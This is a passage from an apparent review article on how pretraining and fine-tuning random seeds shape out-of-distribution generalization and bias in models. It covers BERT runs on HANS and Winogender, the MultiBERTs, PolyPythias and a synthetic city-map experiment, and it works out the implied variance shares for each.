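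Models in the larger cluster did better on the word-overlap items but tended to assume that a premise entails any complete clause inside it. Models in the smaller cluster were more likely to treat sentences as unordered sets of words, yet often did better on the clause items. A seed that helps a model avoid one shortcut may therefore make another more likely. The division is not sharp, since models near the boundary behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed in MNLI accuracy, so in-distribution scores partly indicate which kind of model a run has produced.

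The same team also fine-tuned BERT to recognize duplicate questions from Quora and tested it on questions with rearranged words. They again found clusters that predicted OOD accuracy, this time with new models. During training, some models near the boundary between clusters drifted toward the cluster that generalized better. Models near the center of either cluster moved further in, so longer training would probably not have changed their result.

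All these models started from the same pretrained weights, so fine-tuning the published BERT checkpoint can reach more than one basin. Another checkpoint might lie closer to one basin, and the fine-tuning seed would then matter less. Testing this would require fine-tuning several checkpoints repeatedly. Mixing weights between checkpoints would not be a good substitute, because a barrier might only mean that weights in the same position have unrelated functions.

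### Two kinds of outcome in an image model

The effect also appears in vision models. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took CLIP models, which are pretrained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned them to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical. They used four kinds of object: random closed outlines ("squiggles"), handwritten characters, colored and textured shapes, and photographs of everyday things. They fine-tuned each model on one kind and tested it on the other three, with five seeds for each combination of model and training set.

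A vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles generalized best. Its median accuracy over five runs was 99.6% on new squiggles and between 96.7% and 99.1% on each of the three unfamiliar kinds of object. But one of the runs did substantially worse on all three. The second-best combination, an older type of network (ResNet-50) fine-tuned on handwritten characters, had two such runs out of five. The median doesn't show these failures, because it stays high even when two of the five runs fail. The variance also describes the results poorly, since few or no runs score near the average.

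Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the training data, which they describe as the only randomness in their setup. They also added a new output layer to the pretrained network, so this explanation holds only if that layer started with the same weights in every run. If it did, the experiment shows that data order alone can change how a model generalizes to unfamiliar data, which the 2,100 BERT runs did not show.

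Five runs are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. With one bad run in five, the true rate of bad runs could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. No other combination had a comparable gap on all three test sets at once, though some had little room for one. For example, the vision transformers fine-tuned on photographs had a median accuracy of 50% on squiggles, which is chance.

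As with BERT, the researchers had only one pretrained checkpoint of each type. Another CLIP training run might produce a network that generalizes from squiggles with every data order, or with none.

### Many checkpoints, tested before fine-tuning

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) instead repeated pretraining. They pretrained five BERT-Base and five BERT-Large models with different seeds to see whether tests for social bias give the same result for each model. These tests work on a pretrained model directly, so there is no fine-tuning seed.

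One of the tests, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% is neutral. The BERT-Base models averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. On the pairs about religion, the average was 68.9% and the standard deviation 8.0 points. On StereoSet, a similar test, the average was 57.4% and the standard deviation only 0.7 points.

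The size of the test sets explains part of this. With 1,508 CrowS-Pairs items, independent errors alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, so most of the observed 2.8 points is probably a real difference between checkpoints. The maximum rises to 4.9 points for the 105 items about religion. For StereoSet, with 4,226 items, it is 0.8 points, so test-set noise could account for all the observed variation.

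Aribandi and colleagues also used tests that compare a model's internal representations of different groups and attributes. On some of these tests, models that differed only in their pretraining seed showed associations in opposite directions.

They then fine-tuned all ten checkpoints on three standard datasets and found little difference between them. The BERT-Base models averaged 91.2% on SST-2 (a version of SST), with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and 92.1% on QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation was larger on RTE, at 1.2 points, but that dataset has fewer than 300 validation examples. If each checkpoint was fine-tuned only once, these standard deviations already include variation from fine-tuning.

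The differences from pretraining may survive fine-tuning, since the tests before fine-tuning measured social bias and the tests afterwards measured in-distribution accuracy on other tasks. The 100 BERT models also had nearly identical in-distribution scores but behaved very differently on HANS. To find out whether the differences in bias survive, the researchers would have had to test the fine-tuned models for bias too, with several fine-tuning runs per checkpoint.

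### Ten seeds at five sizes

Unlike BERT, most current language models generate text one piece at a time. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, works this way, but each size originally came from a single training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Including the originals, there are now 50 runs, each with 154 saved versions from different points in training. Anyone can download them, so researchers can fine-tune models that differ only in their pretraining seed without paying for the pretraining.

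Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training documents. It also changes which documents share a sequence, because the training program shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. The release therefore can't show how much each source of randomness contributes.

van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning them. Average accuracy at a given size was similar for almost all seeds. Agreement on individual questions was much lower. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is

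κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. On two sets of science questions, the models at the end of training had a kappa of about 0.5 with the original run of the same size. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 62.5%. Two Pythia models can therefore have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

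Agreement peaked early, at a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there. This is possibly because models early in training rely mainly on word frequency, which is the same for every seed, and only later learn things that differ between runs.

The gap between this and the 93.1% agreement between fine-tuned BERT models doesn't show that the pretraining seed matters more, because models agree less when they are guessing, whichever seed varies. The BERT models had learned a task on which they scored 84%, while many of the science questions are hard for small Pythia models.

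Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if it scored more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on any of four tasks. This rule isn't very strict, since chance alone would put about four or five of the 200 scores outside the limits. Stronger evidence that these two runs were unusual is that they were also the only ones with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error. None of the 40 smaller models had spikes, so the problem may become more common with size, but two cases are too few to tell.

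If such rare runs also generalize differently after fine-tuning, an estimate of *P* depends on whether a study happens to include them. Someone could have spotted these two runs from the training record before any fine-tuning, but might not have spotted a checkpoint that trained smoothly and still generalizes poorly after fine-tuning.

Bias scores also varied a lot between Pythia seeds, as they had between BERT seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this variation mostly reflects small or badly written tests, not real differences in bias. The BERT figures support this explanation better for StereoSet than for CrowS-Pairs as a whole.

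### One fine-tuning run per checkpoint

If researchers fine-tune each checkpoint only once, they can easily mistake *P* + *T* for the effect of pretraining. A recent example is *Pruning DNA Sequence* (Satter, Islam and Islam, 2026), which pretrained models to predict missing or upcoming parts of DNA sequences and then fine-tuned them for tasks such as recognizing the regions where cells start reading a gene. Its method saves compute by dropping sequences from pretraining once the model predicts them well.

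To check that their results were not due to luck, they ran two separate experiments. In one, they fine-tuned a single checkpoint with three seeds. In the other, they pretrained three checkpoints with different seeds and fine-tuned each one once. For the version of their method that they tested both ways, the standard deviations were as follows, on a scale where 100 is a perfect score:

| Model and pretraining data | Benchmark | One checkpoint, three fine-tunings | Three checkpoints, one fine-tuning each | Implied pretraining share |
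|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, many species | GUE | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0% |
| DNABERT-2, human | GUE | 0.36 | 0.50 | 48% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human | GUE | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human | NT-18 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 86% |
| HyenaDNA, human | Genomic Benchmarks | 0.31 | 0.34 | 17% |

Satter and colleagues label the results for three checkpoints "pretraining seed variance", but those results also include variance from fine-tuning. Using one fine-tuning seed for all three would remove only the part of that seed's effect that the checkpoints share.

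The last column, which is not in the paper, is the combined variance minus the fine-tuning variance, divided by the combined variance. Each variance is the square of the standard deviation, and negative estimates are again set to zero. This calculation assumes that the single checkpoint in the first experiment is typical of the others, which the data can't confirm.

The implied shares run from 0% to 86%, probably mainly because the samples are tiny. When each of two variances comes from three runs, the 95% interval for their ratio runs from 1/39 of the estimate to 39 times it. Even the 86% row is compatible with the pretraining seed having no effect. Summing the variances over the five rows gives a pretraining share of about 25%. If the rows were independent and equally variable, the interval around that share would still run from zero to about 80%. They are not fully independent, since the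 Nucleotide Transformer appears twice. The scores also come from ordinary benchmarks, and the split could be different for OOD tests.

Satter and colleagues repeated pretraining only for a heavily pruned version of each model because it took less compute. Pretraining DNABERT-2 on many species took 226 GPU hours with pruning and 1,012 without. After pretraining three checkpoints, they had already used most of the compute that a nested grid needs. Two more fine-tuning runs from each would have completed the grid and given an estimate of *T* from all three checkpoints, although three are too few to estimate *P* with any precision.

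## Grids of BERT checkpoints and fine-tuning runs

Two studies fine-tuned several BERT checkpoints many times each, so the variance from each seed can be estimated. D'Amour and colleagues used five checkpoints with twenty fine-tuning runs each. Sellam and colleagues, a team that included D'Amour, used 25 checkpoints with five runs each. Both teams found that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning. Estimates of its share of the variance, based on their figures, range from about 3% to over 90%. The share depends heavily on whether one compares individual answers or overall scores, and on how much of the network the fine-tuning seed can affect.

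### Using seeds to detect underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues used seeds mainly to test pipelines, which they define as the full procedure for training and validating a model. Developers usually treat any two models that pass validation as equivalent. D'Amour and colleagues checked this assumption with stress tests, which measure behavior that ordinary held-out data barely test. HANS is a stress test for MNLI models.

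The method is to change something nobody would consider a design decision, such as the random seed, and repeat the stress test. If the held-out score stays the same but the stress-test score changes, the pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues give examples from computer vision, medical imaging, genomics, language and predictions from health records.

This reasoning works in only one direction. If the seed makes no difference, some other arbitrary choice still might. The seed can also make no difference because every run fails. For instance, all 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned did badly on passives, so a different fine-tuning seed would not have fixed that problem.

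### Five checkpoints with twenty runs each

For the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each of five separately pretrained BERT-Large checkpoints twenty times, giving 100 models per task.

Some of their tests checked for a gender shortcut. A model that rates how similar two sentences are might rate "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". A model that links pronouns to people might make the same kind of mistake on Winogender. The other tests, for MNLI models, included HANS and an earlier set of stress tests by Naik and colleagues, some of which add an irrelevant phrase to a sentence or misspell a word.

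For each test, D'Amour and colleagues report the *F* statistic, which compares the variance between checkpoints with the variance within them. Among the tests of MNLI models, only the "matched" part of MNLI's own evaluation data, which has the same genres as the training data, showed no clear effect of the pretraining seed (*F* = 1.71). The effect was clear on HANS, the tests by Naik and colleagues, and even the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which has the five genres that the training data lack. The gender tests also showed differences between checkpoints.

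With twenty runs per checkpoint, an *F* of 1.71 implies a pretraining share of 0.71/20.71, or about 3%. If the scores are normally distributed, the *p*-value is about 0.15, and the 95% interval for the share extends from zero to about 40%. The result doesn't rule out a substantial pretraining effect on familiar data.

A statistically significant effect can still be small, however. In a grid of this shape, *F* only has to exceed about 2.5 to be significant at the 5% level, and at that value the pretraining seed accounts for about 7% of the variance. For it to account for half, *F* would have to be 21. A small *p*-value here mostly reflects the large number of fine-tuning runs, which makes even small differences between checkpoints detectable.

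D'Amour and colleagues also warn against using their *p*-values for formal inference, and report them only to give a sense of scale. Their table captions mistakenly invert *F*, defining it as the variance within checkpoints divided by the variance between them, though the main text gives the usual definition. A reader who relied on the captions would take a large *F* as evidence that pretraining hardly matters.

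The five checkpoints also differed on StereoSet, the stereotype test that works directly on a pretrained model, so at least some of their differences seem to exist before fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that experiments like these describe particular checkpoints and not the BERT architecture. Five checkpoints are too few to estimate the pretraining variance precisely.

### The MultiBERTs

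The MultiBERTs are 25 BERT-Base checkpoints that Sellam and colleagues pretrained in runs differing only in their seeds. Each run took two million steps, with 256 passages per step, and the whole set took about 43,000 TPU-hours. For five of the runs, the release also includes 28 versions of each model saved during training, so researchers can study when differences between runs appear.

The recipe differs slightly from the original BERT's. The original text collection is not available, so Sellam and colleagues used a newer one that other researchers had assembled from books and Wikipedia in the same way. They also trained for twice as many steps and used long passages from the start, whereas the original run used short passages for the first 90% of training.

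On most tasks, the original checkpoint scores within the range of the 25 new ones, but it does better than all 25 on QQP, a dataset for detecting duplicate Quora questions, and worse than all 25 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On the second version of SQuAD, the average MultiBERT scores 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher than the original (a 95% interval). Sellam and colleagues couldn't find a single group of settings that reproduced all of the original's scores. New models trained for one million steps matched it on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. Those trained for two million steps matched it on GLUE but scored higher on SQuAD.

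McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all 100 of their models from the original BERT-Base checkpoint, so the models' average HANS score may not be typical of other BERTs. It is hard to tell whether that checkpoint is unusual because of its pretraining seed or because of a slightly different pretraining recipe.

Sellam and colleagues then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of eight GLUE tasks. They made three passes through the training data, tried four learning rates (which set the size of the adjustment after each batch) and reported the best score. The GLUE scores are mostly in-distribution, but the models fine-tuned on MNLI can also be tested out of distribution on HANS.

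### How often two models give the same answer

Sellam and colleagues measured the effect of the two seeds by comparing pairs of models on per-example agreement, the fraction of test examples on which both give the same answer. Some pairs were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while others came from different checkpoints and differed in both seeds.

On MNLI, models from the same checkpoint agreed on 93.6% of examples, close to the 93.1% that McCoy and colleagues found for the original checkpoint. Models from different checkpoints agreed on 90.1%. Agreement was lower on the HANS items where the correct answer is non-entailment and the shortcut therefore fails, at 88.3% for the same checkpoint and 81.9% for different checkpoints.

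These rates are enough to divide the variance. If a fraction *q* of all models from one checkpoint would answer "entailment" on a test example with two possible answers, the variance of the answers is *q*(1 − *q*), as with errors on a single example. Two models from this checkpoint disagree if the first answers "entailment" and the second doesn't, or the reverse. This happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is exactly twice the variance.

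Averaged over checkpoints, the variance within a checkpoint is *T*, so models from the same checkpoint disagree at a rate of 2*T*. Two models from different checkpoints are independent draws of both seeds, so they disagree at a rate of 2(*P* + *T*). Dividing one by the other gives the share of the variance due to fine-tuning:

same-checkpoint disagreement / different-checkpoint disagreement = *T*/(*P* + *T*)

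The fine-tuning share is the disagreement rate between models from the same checkpoint divided by the rate between models from different checkpoints, and the pretraining share is one minus this ratio. For example, suppose that half of the checkpoints have a 90% chance of producing a model that answers "entailment" on one test item, and the other half have a 50% chance. Two models from the same checkpoint disagree 18% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, which averages 34%. Over all checkpoints, 70% of models answer "entailment", so models from different checkpoints disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The fine-tuning share is 34/42, or 81%, and the pretraining share is 19%.

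The following table applies this to the published agreement rates. Sellam and colleagues report agreement and do not calculate shares.

| Test data | Disagreement, same checkpoint | Disagreement, different checkpoints | Implied pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| HANS, all items | 7.8% | 11.9% | 34% |
| HANS, non-entailment items | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.9% | 4.4% | 34% |
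| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 5.0% | 6.8% | 26% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8.5% | 10.3% | 17% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 5.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 8.3% | 9.6% | 14% |
| RTE (entailment, small dataset) | 25.7% | 27.0% | 5% |

By this measure, the fine-tuning seed accounts for more of the variance than the pretraining seed on every dataset. On the non-entailment items in HANS, its share is 11.7/18.1, or about 65%.

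Models fine-tuned from different checkpoints disagree more often than models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, by 3.5 percentage points on MNLI and 6.4 on the non-entailment items of HANS. Sellam and colleagues emphasize how much larger this gap is on HANS, but both rates of disagreement are 1.83 times as high there as on MNLI. The unfamiliar data therefore amplified the effects of both seeds about equally, and the pretraining share stayed at 35%.

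The pretraining seed's share is lower on the three smallest datasets, CoLA, MRPC and RTE. This fits Dodge and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning the larger BERT on these datasets sometimes fails completely. On RTE, two models from the same checkpoint disagree on about a quarter of the examples, so changing the pretraining seed can add little further disagreement. QQP is an exception, because it is a large dataset but its share is only 15%.

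MNLI has three labels, so the argument for two answers doesn't apply directly, but the ratio still works. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the fractions of models that give each label, two models disagree with probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂) + *q*₃(1 − *q*₃). This is the sum of the variances of three yes-or-no variables, one for each label, and each variance splits into *P* and *T* as before. Unlike on a two-label dataset, the resulting share also counts disagreements between two wrong labels, which don't affect accuracy.

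Sellam and colleagues give no margins of error for the agreement rates. If the 35% came from a single score in a grid of 25 checkpoints and five runs, its 95% interval would run from about 18% to 56%. An average over thousands of examples should be more precise, but less so than if the examples were independent, because all of them were tested on the same 25 checkpoints. The learning rate adds a smaller uncertainty. If the compared models used the best learning rate for each checkpoint, and that rate differed between checkpoints, some of the variance attributed to the pretraining seed would come from the learning rate.

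### Individual answers and overall accuracy

If the pretraining share is 35% for individual answers, the share for accuracy can differ, because accuracy is an average over many examples. Some differences between models cancel out in the average, while others accumulate.

In an extreme case, the pretraining share can be far larger for accuracy than for a single answer. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and models from half of the checkpoints get each item right with probability 0.6, while models from the other half do so with probability 0.4. The fine-tuning seed decides each item independently. For a single answer, *P* is 0.01 and *T* is 0.24, so the pretraining share is 4%. For accuracy, *P* is still 0.01 because a checkpoint's advantage is the same on every item, but *T* falls to 0.24/1,000 = 0.00024 because the independent variation averages out. The pretraining share is therefore 98%.

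The pretraining share can also be lower for accuracy than for individual answers. If two checkpoints are good at different items but equally good overall, their differences cancel out in the accuracy, while a fine-tuning seed that makes a model worse on all items still has its full effect. This may happen on MNLI, where the pretraining share is 35% for individual answers in the MultiBERTs but only 3% for accuracy on the matched set in the BERT-Large grid. Checkpoints may therefore affect which MNLI examples a model gets wrong more than how many. The evidence is weak, because the models are of different sizes and the interval around the 3% reaches 40%.

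On HANS, both seeds seem to shift results on many items together. The wide spread among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models showed this for the fine-tuning seed. For the pretraining seed, Sellam and colleagues report that overall accuracy on the non-entailment items varies by nearly 20 points between checkpoints.

The 100 models from the original checkpoint give a rough idea of whether fine-tuning noise alone could produce such a range. Their standard deviation was 12 points on the word-overlap items. On the other two groups of non-entailment items, their scores spanned 13 and 21 points, which suggests standard deviations of about 3 and 4. The standard deviation of an average can't exceed the average of the standard deviations, so the average score over all the non-entailment items would have a standard deviation of about 6 points at most. If checkpoints made no difference, averages of five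 runs would have a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points, and the best and worst of 25 such averages would typically be up to 11 points apart.

If the 20-point difference is between checkpoint averages, it is therefore too large for fine-tuning noise to explain, and by the same rough figures the pretraining share for accuracy would be 30% or more. If the difference is between individual runs, it is weaker evidence, because 125 runs with a standard deviation of 6 points could easily span 20 points even if all checkpoints were equally good. The clear effect of the pretraining seed on HANS in the BERT-Large grid still suggests that at least part of the difference is real.

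### Gender bias with a frozen encoder

The strongest evidence in either study that the pretraining seed matters comes from Winogender. For this test, Sellam and colleagues kept all of BERT's pretrained weights fixed instead of fine-tuning them, and trained a small two-layer network that takes BERT's representations of two phrases and decides whether the phrases refer to the same person. The network learned from OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked such pairs. Sellam and colleagues trained five of these networks on each of the 25 checkpoints, varying the initial weights and data order.

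To measure bias, they first calculated how strongly a model's links between a pronoun and an occupation depend on the pronoun's gender, for each of the 60 occupations in Winogender. They then correlated these 60 numbers with U.S. government statistics on the gender balance of each occupation. A correlation of 0 means the model's gender preferences are unrelated to the statistics, and a correlation near 1 means the preferences follow the statistics closely.

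The checkpoints had similar accuracy (62.6%, with a spread of 1.2 points), but the bias correlation varied from about 0.1 to 0.7. Averaging each checkpoint's five scores gave 0.45 ± 0.11. Averaging random groups of five scores gave 0.45 ± 0.05, which indicates the spread to expect if checkpoints didn't matter.

If the two spreads are standard deviations, the pretraining share is 96%. The variance of the checkpoint averages, *P* + *T*/5, is 0.11² = 0.0121. The variance of the random-group averages, (*P* + *T*)/5, is 0.05² = 0.0025, so *P* + *T* is 0.0125. Solving the two equations gives *P* = 0.0120 and *T* = 0.0005.

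The exact percentage is unreliable because the published figures are rounded to two decimal places. If the unrounded spreads were 0.105 and 0.055, the share would be 66%, and with 25 checkpoints its 95% interval would extend down to about 50%. So the pretraining seed probably accounts for at least half of the variance on this measure, and perhaps nearly all of it.

A follow-up experiment suggests that 96% is too high. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new classifiers from each of five checkpoints, numbered 0 to 4. Four of the checkpoints looked more alike than they had with five runs each, so some of the earlier differences between them must have been noise from training the classifiers. If *T* were only 0.0005, an average of five runs would typically be off by just 0.01, and more runs would hardly have changed the averages.

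The remaining checkpoint, number 1, still stood out, with an average bias correlation of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for checkpoint 0. The Multi-Bootstrap gave a *p*-value of 0.009 for this difference. Sellam and colleagues chose the comparison after seeing that checkpoint 1 was different, so the *p*-value is too low. Five checkpoints form ten pairs, and a cautious correction for the choice of pair multiplies the *p*-value by ten, giving 0.09. But the evidence for a pretraining effect doesn't depend on this pair alone, because the spread across all 25 checkpoints also supports it.

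### Why the shares differ

One likely reason the share is so much higher for gender bias than for individual answers on HANS is averaging. The bias correlation summarizes a model's behavior on 60 occupations, so much of the random variation in single answers cancels out. The agreement rates compare single answers, so they keep all of that variation. If the variation comes mainly from the fine-tuning seed, as in the coin-flip example, the pretraining share will be much higher for a summary score.

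The other reason is that the encoder was frozen in the Winogender experiment. When a developer fine-tunes the whole network, the fine-tuning seed can affect every weight, including those that determine how BERT represents a word. In this experiment, the seed could affect only the small network on top of the encoder. All five classifiers on a checkpoint therefore received the same representations of "nurse" and "she", and they could differ only in how they used any association between the two in those representations.

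This restriction makes *T* smaller, so the Winogender share probably overestimates the role of the pretraining seed in ordinary fine-tuning. It comes closer to measuring how much the checkpoints differ before fine-tuning. Developers who keep a pretrained model's weights fixed and train a small component on top can still expect the choice of checkpoint to matter more than the seed for that component.

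The two explanations are hard to separate with these data. A direct test would be to fine-tune the whole network on the same pronoun task, with several runs per checkpoint, and calculate the same bias correlation. If the share fell from over 60% to around a third, the frozen encoder would be the main reason. If it stayed high, averaging would be a better explanation. Checkpoints in the BERT-Large grid also differed on tests of gender bias, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to the MultiBERTs.

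A better estimate for HANS would need no new training. Sellam and colleagues plot accuracy on the non-entailment items for all five runs of each of the 25 checkpoints. The 125 accuracies behind that figure would directly give *P* and *T* for overall accuracy, based on whole-network fine-tuning and a reasonable number of checkpoints.

### An intervention on every checkpoint

Sellam and colleagues also tested whether counterfactual data augmentation, a method for reducing gender bias, works equally well on different checkpoints. The method adds copies of the pretraining sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped, so that "she" appears with "doctor" about as often as "he" does. This is meant to weaken the association between pronouns and occupations.

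In the main experiment, they pretrained each of the 25 checkpoints for another 50,000 steps on such data and then trained new classifiers. In a paired comparison, the bias correlation fell by an average of 0.162 (*p* = 0.001), and accuracy barely changed.

Bias fell for most checkpoints but not all, and the size of the reduction varied. The correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the treatment and from about 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. The models at 0.7 must therefore have fallen by at least 0.3, almost twice the average reduction, while those at 0.1 could fall by only about 0.1. A researcher with a single checkpoint could have concluded that the method works very well or that it does almost nothing.

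The result would be even less reliable if the researcher compared an untreated checkpoint with a treated one from a separate pretraining run. With a standard deviation of 0.11 between checkpoints, two untreated checkpoints typically differ by about 0.16, which is as large as the method's average effect. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 more checkpoints from scratch on the augmented data. Their average bias correlation was 0.064 lower than that of the checkpoints with 50,000 extra steps. This difference was no longer significant once the Multi-Bootstrap resampled both checkpoints and examples.

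The experiment shows that changing the pretraining text can reduce the bias, but not why checkpoints trained on the same text differed so much in bias. Yang and Park raise the same objection to both BERT grids. They think the grids establish that the pretraining seed matters after fine-tuning but do not isolate the cause.

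## A synthetic world with 278 pretraining runs

To look for the cause, Yang and Park used models small enough to pretrain hundreds of times. They trained 278 that differed only in the pretraining seed, compared with 25 in the larger BERT grid. They also replaced natural text with an artificial world, so they knew exactly what each model should have learned. Before looking inside the models, they measured how much each seed matters.

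### Cities without a map

The world comes from Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). Park placed 5,075 real cities on a flat map, added 100 invented ones in the Atlantic, and gave each city a random number as its name. Yang and Park use the same number of cities, 5,175.

The models are trained on statements about the map, not on the map itself. For example, `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728` means that cities 6400 and 8995 are 728 units apart. In Park's version, a unit is a tenth of a degree of latitude or longitude. There are seven kinds of statement, and Park's list includes angles, triangle areas, compass directions and whether two lines cross. One statement isn't enough to locate a city, but many statements about the same city narrow down its position relative to the others. A model that works out these positions can predict statements that weren't in its training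 data.

Half of the pretraining examples introduce one to four temporary points, give their coordinates and then state facts about them. A model can use these examples to learn how distances and angles depend on coordinates, but the coordinates of the 5,175 cities never appear.

Each model is a six-layer transformer, the same general kind of network as BERT and Pythia, with about 1.6 million weights. It learns to predict the statements character by character over 656,000 steps of 128 examples each.

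Fine-tuning then teaches the model a new task. Given four cities, it must output the signed angle between the direction from the first to the second and the direction from the third to the fourth. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, and in every fine-tuning example all four cities belong to the same group. The in-distribution test uses new examples of this kind. The OOD test mixes the groups, for example by comparing the direction from Lima to Chicago with the direction from Paris to Delhi.

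The pretraining statements freely relate cities in one group to cities in the other, but the fine-tuning data contain nothing about how the groups relate, so a model can only learn this in pretraining. In the HANS test, by contrast, the fine-tuning data (MNLI) contain at least a few hundred pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. Before seeing any results, we would therefore expect the pretraining seed to matter more here than it did for BERT.

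### Similar losses, different scores

Yang and Park fine-tuned all 278 checkpoints once, with the same fine-tuning seed. The checkpoints' final pretraining losses fall within a 5% band, but their out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning ranges from 0.07 to 0.50.

They used three baselines to decide which scores count as real generalization. Random answers score about 0.06, because an answer can be off by up to 10 degrees in either direction out of 360. Always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. For the third baseline, they pretrained models without any statement that relates the two groups. These models had almost no way to learn how the groups fit together, and in 30 fine-tuning runs they scored between 0.05 and 0.20. Yang and Park therefore set the cut-off at 0.205 and sorted the checkpoints into four tiers:

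| Tier | OOD accuracy | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.40 or more | 3 |
| Good | 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| Boundary | 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| Bad | 0.205 or less | 216 |

So 78% of the checkpoints did no better than models that had almost no chance of learning the relation. The other 62 passed the cut-off, which is too many to be explained by luck. None of the 30 baseline runs passed it, and Yang and Park calculate with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such runs would pass by luck. That would be at most 28 of the 278 checkpoints.

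Each score is the highest OOD accuracy that Yang and Park recorded as they repeatedly tested a model during fine-tuning. Accuracy often fell after its peak. Two checkpoints from the good tier finished fine-tuning at 0.25 to 0.27, and a super checkpoint that had peaked at 0.40 or more finished no higher than 0.23. A developer without OOD data wouldn't know when to stop fine-tuning, so the final scores are a better guide to what users would get. Yang and Park split the variance only for peak scores, and the split for final scores could be different.

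### Two grids, two shares

With one fine-tuning run per checkpoint, the range from 0.07 to 0.50 reflects both seeds. To separate them, Yang and Park drew 43 checkpoints at random and fine-tuned each one ten times. They report *F* = 28.9 and a pretraining share of 73.6%, which matches the share formula (27.9/37.9). If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the share is about 64% to 82%, much narrower than five checkpoints would give.

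The 89.9% share from the earlier formula example comes from Yang and Park's other grid, which has seven checkpoints with fourteen fine-tuning runs each (*F* = 125). They chose the checkpoints to span all four tiers. Two of the seven came from the top two tiers, compared with about one in nineteen of all checkpoints.

Choosing checkpoints this way pushes their averages apart. The medians of the seven have a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.036 between checkpoints in the random grid. It also raises the fine-tuning variance, because three of the seven are boundary checkpoints, which are the most sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. The *F* statistic implies a fine-tuning standard deviation of about 0.04 in the chosen grid, compared with 0.021 in the random one. The pretraining variance is therefore about twelve times as large in the chosen grid, and the fine-tuning variance about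 four times as large. This makes the ratio between them about three times as large, so the random grid's 73.6% is the better estimate for the procedure.

Even the random grid may not represent all 278 checkpoints well. The grid's total standard deviation is √(0.036² + 0.021²) = 0.042. Suppose the 278 scores average about 0.15, close to the median of 0.151 that Yang and Park found in a related experiment. Then the 62 checkpoints above the cut-off alone would give the full set a standard deviation of at least 0.046. The random sample may have too few of the best checkpoints, which would make its estimate of *P* too low. A sample of 43 has about a 60% chance of including none of the three super checkpoints.

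The other problem is the spread among low scores. The 30 baseline runs scored from 0.05 to 0.20. If those scores are normally distributed, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.037, nearly as large as the 0.042 for the whole random grid. Much of the variation behind the 74% could therefore be between models that all fail to generalize, some of which happen to guess better than others. One could check this by recording only whether each of the 430 runs scores above 0.205 and splitting the variance of that yes-or-no result instead.

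### Boundary checkpoints and the floor

The grid of seven is more useful for showing how the effect of the fine-tuning seed differs between checkpoints. Each row gives the OOD accuracy of one checkpoint over fourteen fine-tuning runs:

| Tier | Lowest | Median | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 | 0.110 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 | 0.040 |
| Boundary | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 | 0.178 |
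| Boundary | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.168 |
| Boundary | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 | 0.214 |
| Bad | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.050 |
| Bad | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.032 |

The super and good checkpoints never scored below 0.31 and the bad ones never scored above 0.10, so no fine-tuning seed made a bad checkpoint score higher than a good one. The three boundary checkpoints landed on both sides of the cut-off. Judging by the ranges, they account for about 86% of the fine-tuning variance in the grid. The fine-tuning seed gives each of them a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.06, which is more than the standard deviation of 0.036 between randomly drawn checkpoints. For a boundary checkpoint, the fine-tuning seed may therefore matter more than one would expect from the 74%.

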